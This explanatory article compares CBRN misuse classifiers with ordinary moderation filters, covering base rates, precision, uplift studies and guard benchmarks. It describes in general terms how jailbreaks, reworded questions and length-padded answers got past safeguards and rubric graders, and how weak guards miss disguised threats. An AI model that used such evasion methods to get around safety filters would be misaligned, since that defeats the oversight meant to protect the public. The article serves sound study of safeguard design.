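# Why Filtering for Catastrophic Misuse Differs from Ordinary Content Moderation

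## The two kinds of filter and the errors they make

Companies that run online platforms and AI models use automatic filters to find text and images they do not want to carry or produce. Most of these filters do ordinary content moderation, which means detecting hateful, sexual, harassing, violent or self-harm content. Since 2025, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have also run catastrophic-misuse filters to stop their models from helping someone cause mass casualties, mainly with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Both kinds of filter use classifiers, and both can flag something harmless or let something harmful through.

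### From an exchange to a flag

A classifier is a program that scores how likely an input is to belong to some class, in this case harmful content. The score is usually between 0 and 1. In a chat product, the natural unit to score is the exchange, meaning one user message and the model's answer.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, covers several ways of building such a classifier. The quickest to set up is to ask a general-purpose language model whether the text is harmful and have it answer yes, no or with a probability. This requires an extra model run for every text checked. A developer can instead train a language model on labelled examples to return scores directly, which takes longer to set up but is cheaper and faster to run. The engineering is similar enough across both kinds of filter that the Forum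 lists Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard, which sort text into several types of harm, under this heading alongside Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a CBRN filter.

A linear probe takes even less compute. It takes the activations, the intermediate numbers that the main model computes as it processes text, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe can score every token (a word or piece of a word) separately, so its builder has to choose whether to use the average score or the highest. One dangerous line in a long, otherwise harmless answer barely changes the average but can raise the highest score.

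A filter flags an exchange when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, pass through a filter with a threshold of 0.5.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100 (80%). Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 80 out of 125 (64%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags, here 45 out of 900 (5%). Recall and the false-alarm rate each come from a single row of the table, while precision comes from a column, so it also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all exchanges that are harmful (10% here).

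With the threshold raised to 0.8, the same classifier might flag only 60 of the harmful exchanges and 9 of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 87% and the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, but the classifier misses 40 harmful exchanges instead of 20. At 0.2, it might flag 95 harmful exchanges and 180 harmless ones. It then misses only five harmful exchanges, but an operator who blocks everything flagged would refuse a fifth of the harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the developer needs a better classifier to reduce both.

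### Ordinary moderation: the OpenAI example

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), by a team at OpenAI, is one of the fuller public accounts of an ordinary moderation classifier. It sets out five top-level categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It divides the first three by severity. Sexual content ranges from medical or educational material, which the system permits, through erotica and depictions of acts that could be illegal, to anything sexual that involves minors. Hateful content ranges from neutral mentions of a group and slurs quoted for commentary, through derogatory stereotypes, to calls for violence. The grades for violence are neutral depiction, threats or support, and extremely graphic material.

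The model returns eight scores for each text, one for each of the five categories and one for the worst grade in each of the three graded categories. The team acknowledged a weakness in the taxonomy. Its rules count "I will kill you" as violence, though the sentence may be unobjectionable in a novel.

To train the model, the team had people label a selection of text from OpenAI's traffic. Some of the text was chosen at random, some because the current version of the model had scored it high, and some because its score was close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. The team included the last two groups because random sampling turns up so little harmful text. Self-harm, for example, appeared in only 0.04% of sampled prompts. At the start, the team found so few existing examples of self-harm and very graphic violence that it had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, write some.

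OpenAI offered the classifier to outside developers through its Moderation endpoint, which takes a text and returns scores and flags. The developer decides how to use them. In September 2024 the company replaced its text-only moderation model with one built on GPT-4o, which also reads images. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the writing-assistant company Grammarly and the audio company ElevenLabs were among the users. The new model's scores are closer to true probabilities, so roughly four in five texts that score 0.8 on a category should violate the policy. It also added two categories for instructions for wrongdoing, "illicit" and "illicit/violent".

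That model is still in use. OpenAI's current developer guide lists thirteen categories, none specific to CBRN weapons. The closest is "illicit/violent", which covers advice on illegal acts that refers to violence or to obtaining a weapon.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives results by category as the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds; a perfect classifier scores 1. The model scored 0.950 on sexual content and 0.841 on self-harm, but 0.725 on "illicit/violent", 0.673 on self-harm instructions and 0.637 on threatening harassment. The ranking is rough because these are text-only tests from 2024 and the measure varies with the share of harmful examples in the test set. Still, the results give no reason to think that a developer worried about weapons could rely on the general tool.

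### How CBRN filters entered products

AI companies had long trained their models to refuse questions about making biological or chemical weapons, but users could get around this training with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its safeguards are meant to prevent. In January 2025 Anthropic's researchers released a paper on a filter that adds a separate layer of defence, and the company summarised it the next month in a post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The name comes from a written "constitution" that lists the kinds of content the filter should allow or block. For instance, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

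Claude, Anthropic's own model, used this list to generate many artificial prompts and answers, both permitted and forbidden. The researchers then varied these by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained two classifiers on the result, one for what users send and one for what the model writes. They also added a set of harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms. Markov and colleagues had used artificial text to fill gaps in a supply of real examples, but Anthropic used it as the main supply. This is probably because hardly anyone's logs contain enough genuine attempts at a chemical weapon to learn from, and a company would not want to wait for them.

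An early version held up well under red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard) but refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers had to rework it before it was practical.

The filter went into service in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules requiring stronger protections for more capable models. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the safeguards apply to a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. They also apply when the company has been unable to rule out that ability.

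OpenAI followed within weeks, writing in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology. High is a level in its Preparedness Framework, which serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's policy, and it means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser and runs code, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, which activated the associated safeguards. It did the same in August for the reasoning model in GPT-5. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence that either model had reached that level. Both companies turned their filters on as a precaution, before anyone had shown that the danger was real.

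Safeguards may not have tightened steadily since then. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, a short July 2026 item relaying *Wall Street Journal* reporting, states that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating again in the autumn of 2025. The claim is second-hand, and a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean a weaker filter, but the rating triggers the safeguards.

By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in this domain, with safeguards adapted to each. Its newest documentation is the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026. In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that both versions of the model meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and wrote that it is beginning to prepare for the next level, Critical.

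SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared variants of the larger model with different safeguards switched on. With OpenAI's biological classifiers disabled, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening, so the model's own training to refuse had largely failed on that task. OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards also refused every request, so the safeguards outside the model seem to have worked where the early variant's training did not. This is only one benchmark, but it illustrates why a company would want a filter separate from the model.

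### Before, during and after the answer

Anthropic's system, as the company described it in May 2025, has a check at each stage of an exchange. One classifier reads the user's message. If the message passes, Claude begins to answer, and a second classifier monitors the answer in real time and can block it. A specially trained classifier is especially useful here because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, it can vet a response while the model is still generating it. Afterwards, slower and more powerful classifiers search the traffic offline for jailbreaks that got past the first two. They run too late to stop an answer, but they can use far more computation because no user is waiting for them. Under vetted access, Anthropic exempts some customers from the real-time classifiers after manually checking who they are and how well they protect their systems.

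Ordinary moderation works differently in an application that an outside developer builds on GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's moderation tools. The developer can send the user's message to the moderation endpoint before the model answers, and stop there if the score is too high. Nothing checks the answer while the model writes it. If the application streams the text, showing it as it is written, the moderation scores arrive only once the output is complete, by which time the user may have read it. The developer can hold the answer back until the scores arrive, or show it and follow up later by sending the exchange to a human reviewer or taking action on the account. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

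The two kinds of filter differ more clearly in who controls them than in when they run. A developer who uses OpenAI's Moderation endpoint picks the threshold and the consequence, and can ignore the scores. With a catastrophic-misuse filter, the company that runs the model makes those choices for everyone, and a customer who wants them relaxed has to apply. An ordinary filter can also run before the user sees the answer. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, for example, OpenAI runs a monitor that checks the prompt before generation and the finished picture before the user sees it, against its content policies in general.

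The arithmetic of the table is the same for both kinds of filter. The two filters differ in the base rate of harmful exchanges, the adversary who tries to get past them, how much of each error the operator can tolerate, and how serious a single miss is.

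## Defining what the filter must catch

Someone has to decide which exchanges are harmful before anyone can count a filter's misses or false alarms. Rules on hateful or sexual content concern the text, so anyone who has the text and the rule can reach a decision, though two people may decide differently. With CBRN weapons, the same paragraph can appear in a university textbook and in an answer to someone planning an attack. The harm lies in uplift, which is how much the AI increases a person's ability to cause harm. A filter has access only to the words, without knowledge of who the person is or what they could have found without the AI.

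### Rules about text

Markov and colleagues called the lines between their categories inherently subjective, partly because the people who label the training examples come from different social and cultural backgrounds. When the instructions were vague, these labelers relied on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels made the categories harder for the model to learn. The team therefore held regular calibration sessions to review borderline texts and cases where outside labelers disagreed with OpenAI's own auditors. It then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples.

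Severity levels also reduced disagreement. A call to kill the members of a group and a claim that they are dishonest are both hostile, but an annotator with only one box to tick has to mark both or leave one unmarked. With several levels, the annotator can record the difference.

If one text in a thousand is harmful, an annotator who marks everything harmless will agree with the auditor 99.9% of the time. To measure disagreement, the team therefore audited two small samples for each category. One was ten texts that annotators had labelled as undesired, which exposed false alarms. The other was ten texts to which the model gave a probability above 50% of being undesired, which provided an estimate of recall. The team also looked for labelling mistakes by splitting the training data in half, training a model on each half and using it to score the other. Auditors checked a random portion of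 the texts where model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of those were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the disputed texts.

The procedure treats the auditor's reading as correct. This works for hate or sexual content because the auditor has nearly everything needed to decide. It works less well for self-harm. Markov and colleagues define that category as text that graphically describes or supports self-harm, but a company filters such text largely because it may harm a vulnerable reader, whom the annotator can't see.

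### A list of permitted and restricted topics

Anthropic specified its CBRN filter through a written constitution that describes permitted and restricted content. In the published example for chemical weapons, permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Restricted content includes information on acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production.

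The permitted categories matter because they share much of their vocabulary with the restricted ones. A pupil who asks why heat speeds up a reaction uses words that a weapon-maker would also use, and a classifier trained only on the restricted categories could learn to block those words. Anthropic's researchers called the permitted categories essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. They substantially expanded these categories, among other changes, when they reworked the early version that had refused too much.

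A constitution serves some of the same purposes as labelling instructions in ordinary moderation. The people who write it settle borderline cases by writing a rule, which they can change when the threat changes. Outsiders can read the constitution to see what the filter is supposed to block. But the classifier may still misinterpret it, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists as a weakness. Disagreement also moves from the annotators to the people who write the constitution, who have to judge which topics would help someone build a weapon.

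Anthropic's researchers gave three conditions for significant uplift. A non-expert has to be able to get accurate information reliably, because they usually can't check it themselves. The model has to help with the vast majority of the separate questions they need guidance on. And the answers have to be detailed, correct and specific. High-school chemistry doesn't meet the last condition, even when the person asking about it is alarming.

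### Grading an answer by rubric

An answer on a restricted topic can be vague, evasive or wrong, so the topic alone doesn't show whether the answer would help anyone. In their tests, Anthropic's researchers used a rubric to judge answers, a list of points that a detailed answer would contain. They drew up the rubric for each forbidden question from the answers of a "helpful-only" model, one trained to be useful but not to refuse. A language model then graded each new answer against the rubric, and the answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half the average of the helpful-only answers. If those answers averaged eight points, for example, a new answer needed at least four to count as harmful.

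The threshold of one half is a choice, and the researchers did not use it everywhere. They also reported results for a stricter standard, under which an answer had to match the unguarded model's level of detail. In a later automated test, an answer had to cover a quarter of the topics in the unguarded answers, include at least two distinct harmful topics, and contain no refusal. The same answer could therefore count as a filter failure in one test but not in another.

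Attackers exploited weaknesses in the rubric. Some reworded forbidden questions until they looked innocent, and others got the model to write answers so long that they collected points through length alone. The researchers thought many of these high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. Rewording probably also lowered scores by changing what the questions meant. When the researchers ran a sample of the attackers' prompts on the helpful-only model, which had no safeguards, only about 16% of the attempts reached the rubric's threshold. The researchers acknowledged that the rubric had trouble separating harmless knowledge from information someone could act on. Answers also score higher when they resemble another model's answer, so one that repeats that model's mistakes can still score well.

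Automated grading of this sort is still hard. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (July 2026), a study of biology assistants, could not establish that a safeguard had removed hazardous content, because no automatic grader passed the study's qualification test on fresh answers. The study uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark scores, which it explicitly distinguishes from any change in what people can do.

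### Uplift as a difference

A team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights has proposed a more exact definition. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out high-consequence CBRN misuse that is attributable to the model, relative to public tools alone. This is a counterfactual difference, between what happens with the model and what would have happened without it:

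uplift = (average result with the model and public tools) − (average result with public tools alone)

Researchers can't observe the same person with and without a model at the same time, so they compare groups. If 30 in 100 people complete a task with a search engine and 36 in 100 complete it with a search engine and a model, the uplift is six percentage points, or a ratio of 1.2. An answer that copies a library book may contain dangerous material but provide almost no uplift.

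The result depends on whom the study recruits. Gupta and colleagues wanted people with a little relevant training, usually at least one college course but no completed degree in the field. They excluded skilled people, reasoning that they could plan an attack without help. That choice matches most companies' safety frameworks, but it leaves out people between novice and expert. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

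Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Anthropic has argued for comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that used another freely downloadable model, Kimi K3, as the baseline and found no statistically significant difference. That baseline is reasonable for measuring what one more release adds when Kimi K3 is already available, but it cannot show whether both models help people far more than a search engine does. As public models improve, the measured uplift from the same answer can also shrink.

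Gupta and colleagues tested a pre-release model with 527 participants who wrote attack plans in fictional scenarios. One group worked without the model, one had it from the start, and one wrote a plan without it, then revised the plan with it the next day. This let the researchers separate "generative" uplift, where the model helps someone create a plan, from "revisionist" uplift, where it helps improve an existing one. Experts rated the plans' accuracy, completeness and chances of success without knowing which plans had involved the model.

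Uplift counted as material only if the improvement on at least one measure was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, or ten percentage points for a likelihood rated from 0 to 100%. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones.

Only the radiological domain met this standard. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. A classifier trained to catch expert-level chemistry would have flagged most of the chemical instruction, although the study found no material uplift from it.

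The negative results warrant some caution. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, which lowers the risk of reporting uplift that doesn't exist but raises the risk of missing uplift that does. In a safety test, missing real uplift may be worse. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are expert guesses about what would have worked. Amazon was also testing its own model. It reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds after further training and an update to the moderation system.

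### At the bench and at the screen

The largest published trial in a physical laboratory comes from the research group Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models were those available from June to August 2025, with their safety classifiers off, so the trial measured how much they could help without that filter. Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence.

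The primary endpoint was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but with so few successes the trial had little chance of detecting one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

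They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they had not specified in advance, and estimated that people with AI succeeded on a typical task at 1.42 times the internet-only rate. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either lowering or raising the chance of success. People with AI did get further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of them than of the internet-only group reached the step. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

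Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks rather than one continuous project. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop such models, was one of two funders with a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers said the funders had no authority over the design.

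The modest result is surprising given the models' test scores. In a post published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers recalled that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Novices have done far better on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight benchmarks and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so the participants were not using them to full effect. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Two weaknesses of the study are that participants knew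 whether they had AI and that a few found some of the test questions online.

Both teams used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, and compared them with the internet, but they counted different things as success. A developer who defines harm by benchmark answers will conclude that these models helped novices a great deal, while one who waits for a significant laboratory result would have had no grounds for a filter in 2025. I would give more weight to the laboratory results in judging whether a novice can finish the work, and to the benchmarks in judging which kinds of answer deserve attention, though neither provides a list of topics to filter.

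The newer trials do not close the gap because neither Amazon's participants nor Reflection AI's did laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published seven months after Hong and colleagues' trial, still cites that trial's mid-2025 result for what novices can do in the laboratory.

### When the definition is wrong

In August 2026 the bioinformatics company LatchBio tested six openly available safety classifiers, known as guards, on 73 biology problems. Of these, 33 were dangerous tasks written for red-teaming, some of them disguised, and 40 were routine research. Each guard judged each problem three times and the majority verdict counted. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports both kinds of error, with these results for four of the guards:

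| Guard | Dangerous tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its most aggressive threshold | 24% | more than 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

A filter that flagged tasks at random would flag the same share of red-team tasks as legitimate ones. Only Llama Guard 4 did better than chance, and it blocked 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks. Shieldstral, a new classifier from Mistral, tended to score legitimate tasks as more dangerous than red-team ones, so changing its threshold would not fix it.

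Llama Guard 4 applied the category that covers biological weapons to legitimate research 34 times and to real threats three times. It caught most of the threats under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they came with scripts or data files. Qwen3Guard labelled a project on malaria control as sexual content. The routine tasks that the guards most often blocked contained a well-known disease or hazard name, and LatchBio speculates that the guards reacted to these names.

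The test has limits as evidence. LatchBio wrote the benchmark and decided which tasks count as dangerous and which as routine, and it has an interest in what it calls uninterrupted biological research. Some of its numbers are inconsistent. It reports an overall accuracy of about 28% for Nemotron, but the two rates in the table imply about 52%. Calling every problem safe would have been right 55% of the time. The guards also had to read raw genetic data as text, which sometimes sent one of them, WildGuard, into repeating loops. All six guards check only inputs, so the test is weak evidence about the layered systems that Anthropic or OpenAI run.

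LatchBio also concedes that some of the guards had not learned to recognise tasks like these. Only Llama Guard 4 explicitly lists biological weapons as a harm. LatchBio argues that the tasks should have been in scope anyway, because biological weapons are a central concern for many AI developers. That is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on a general guard to stop such weapons, but less fair to a guard built for another purpose.

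The results for Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard are harder to excuse, because LatchBio gave both a written biosecurity policy. It required them to refuse content that provides "meaningful uplift" towards biological weapons and to allow defensive work that provides none. gpt-oss-safeguard, which shows its reasoning, identified the malaria project as defensive but blocked it on the grounds that a specific engineering design would provide uplift. On a disguised threat, it accepted the innocent description and didn't examine the design. The policy used the right concept but left the classifier to judge what the user could do without the content, with no information about the user or the alternatives. Anthropic's constitution at least spares the classifier that judgement, because it already translates a view of uplift into topics.

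Ordinary moderation filters make a similar mistake with names. An early version of Markov and colleagues' model scored the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To make the model learn the combination of insult and target, the team added 69,000 artificial sentences that attached insults to groups of people and to objects such as a black blanket. The area under its precision–recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. Any reader could see that the phrase was harmless, but it takes a biologist to see that a request full of alarming pathogen names is routine, or that a dull one about crops is not routine.

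Anthropic has had to correct its own definition of what a biology filter must catch. According to the trade outlet Forkast, in August 2026 the company rewrote the constitution for the biology classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model and retrained the classifier to separate everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results from research that could contribute to a weapon. Harmless biology questions then triggered the filter about 85% less often. Questions on virology, toxicology, molecular design and drug design still go to a less capable model, regardless of who asks them.

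## Estimating how rare the target is and what an alarm means

A company that has defined what its filter must catch still has to estimate how often it occurs, because the same classifier can produce alarms that are mostly right at one base rate and almost always wrong at another. In the hypothetical table of 1,000 exchanges, one in ten was harmful. On real services, each ordinary harm makes up between one text in seventy and one in several thousand. Serious attempts at a CBRN weapon are probably so much rarer that a random sample of traffic would be unlikely to contain one.

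### Ordinary harms

Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled, or about one in 6,000, and gave a rate of 0.04% for self-harm. In a separate experiment, they labelled texts drawn at random from OpenAI's traffic and found sexual content in 1.49%, harassment in 0.55%, violence in 0.48%, hateful content in 0.17% and self-harm in 0.09%. This self-harm rate is about twice the earlier one, but it seems to rest on about 6,000 texts. That would mean only five or six examples, so chance alone could account for the difference.

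OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of the users active in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The rate per user is higher mainly because each person sends many messages, most of them about something else. The rate per message is close to Markov and colleagues' 0.04%, but this is partly a coincidence, because they judged the text itself, while OpenAI in 2025 looked for signs that the writer was in danger. OpenAI warned that with events this rare, small differences in method can change the numbers a great deal.

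Large platforms have far more material to count. Meta estimates the "prevalence" of each type of violation, meaning how often people encounter it. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 was 0.07–0.08% for nudity and sexual activity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. Meta already filters the platforms it measures, so these figures understate the base rate before filtering.

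These estimates also change over time. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was at 0.15–0.16% two quarters earlier, and Meta attributed the rise to real-world events. Other changes come from the measurement itself. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trains the reviewers who label the samples, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Even an estimate based on many real violations can shift by half when the labelling changes.

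### CBRN attacks and the people who ask about them

A company can count the people who ask about CBRN weapons, but it can't observe what they mean to do with the answer. In July 2026, The Decoder relayed *Wall Street Journal* reporting that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes. That count doesn't show how many of them had a plan. A tally of banned accounts would have the same weakness, because a company bans people for what they typed.

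Past attacks provide an indirect estimate of how rare the target is. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Chemical attacks can also fall far short of what the attackers intended. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people by releasing sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, but a better method of dispersal might have killed hundreds. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, so evidently very few people with relevant skills want to use them this way.

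This record is a poor guide to the number of harmful exchanges. It covers attacks and leaves out plots abandoned at the planning stage, when a plotter would be most likely to consult a chatbot. One plotter might also ask hundreds of questions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay quoted by Transformer that powerful AI could give malicious people of average ability the skill they lack. If he is right, past attacks were rare partly because of a skill barrier that AI is lowering, so their frequency may not predict the frequency of future attacks.

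However many plotters there are, two much larger groups ask about the same subjects. One consists of researchers and students who ask about pathogens and toxins for their work, along with many other people who ask because of something in the news. The other consists of users who test the filter, for pay or for fun, by asking for dangerous material they don't intend to use.

Anthropic has encountered both groups with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which it built with the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Anthropic found that the classifier flagged some benign conversations in live use, and gave recent events in the Middle East as an example of what prompted them. The classifier also caught prompts from the company's own red-teamers, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear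 Misuse*.

A filter meant to find dangerous content is right to flag a red-teamer's prompt, but the same flag is a false alarm if the filter is meant to find dangerous people. People who probe filters can also produce a great deal of dangerous content. In tests of a newer CBRN filter, which Anthropic described in January 2026, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours. This shows how easily a small group with no plan to cause harm could send more of the prompts in the logs than any plausible group of plotters. The red-teamers worked in an organised programme, so the number doesn't show how common probing is among ordinary users.

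### From base rate to precision

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, follows from three quantities: the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Out of *N* exchanges, *N* × *b* are harmful and the filter flags a share *r* of them. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) are harmless and the filter flags a share *f* of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms, *N* cancels out:

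precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Bayes' rule converts the chance of an alarm given a harmful exchange into the chance of a harmful exchange given an alarm. The two invented cases below assume a service with 100 million exchanges a day. The self-harm case uses the base rate from Markov and colleagues. The CBRN case uses a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the share of live traffic that Anthropic's newer filter flagged. The 100 harmful CBRN exchanges are a guess, perhaps ten people asking ten questions each.

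| | Self-harm filter | CBRN filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges a day | 40,000 (0.04%) | 100 (0.0001%) |
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Correct alarms | 36,000 | 95 |
| False alarms | 499,800 | about 50,000 |
| Precision | 6.7% | 0.19% |

The CBRN filter has better recall than the self-harm filter and a tenth of its false-alarm rate, but its alarms are far less likely to be correct. About one in 15 self-harm alarms is real, compared with one in 527 CBRN alarms. Changing one input of the CBRN case at a time shows where the difference comes from.

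| Change to the CBRN case | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 50,000 | 0.20% |
| Recall falls to 50% | 50 | 50,000 | 0.10% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.005% | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Harmful exchanges rise to 1,000 | 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| Harmful exchanges rise to 40,000, as for self-harm | 38,000 | 49,980 | 43% |

Perfect recall would barely improve precision. Cutting false alarms tenfold raises precision about tenfold, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in a million for half of all alarms to be correct. The last row applies the same classifier to a harm as common as self-harm, where nearly half of its alarms are correct. The true precision for CBRN is unknown because the number of harmful exchanges is unknown. It would be about 0.002% with one harmful exchange a day and 16% with 10,000.

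People tend to judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is. This is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the point to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

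Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even if a detector caught every break-in, its false-alarm rate would have to be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false-alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of break-ins would still have 58% real alarms. But if it caught every break-in with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what such a system can do. The same holds for a CBRN filter, whose target may be even rarer.

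Ordinary moderation can avoid this problem when violations are common. Meta puts its enforcement precision, the share of its removals that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company removed less than 1% of all content that quarter, and less than 0.1% by mistake. If it removed 0.5% of everything posted and a tenth of those removals were wrong, its false-alarm rate would be about 0.05%, the same as the invented CBRN filter's, but its precision would be 90% instead of 0.19%. Meta's precision figures also reflect human reviewers' work, and they can be high even if many violations stay up.

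### What an alarm shows about a person

An alarm multiplies the odds that an exchange is harmful by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate. For the hypothetical CBRN filter, this factor is 0.95 / 0.0005, or 1,900. Although that is strong evidence by most standards, the odds started at one in a million, so the exchange is almost certainly harmless even after an alarm. Such an alarm may be reason enough to withhold one answer, but it is very weak evidence about the person who asked, and too weak on its own to justify a referral to the police.

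Harmless users also accumulate alarms. If false alarms fell at random, someone who sent 1,000 harmless messages a year would have a 39% chance of setting off the filter at least once. In practice, a virologist would set it off repeatedly, while most people never would. A second alarm from the same account therefore adds less evidence than an independent one would, because the virologist's second alarm usually has the same innocent cause as the first. If the two alarms were independent evidence, the second would multiply the odds of real harm by another 1,900, raising the probability to about 78%.

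A second check on the same exchange helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the filter Anthropic described in January 2026, a linear probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a language-model classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines the outcome. Anthropic tested the filter on live traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the real service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

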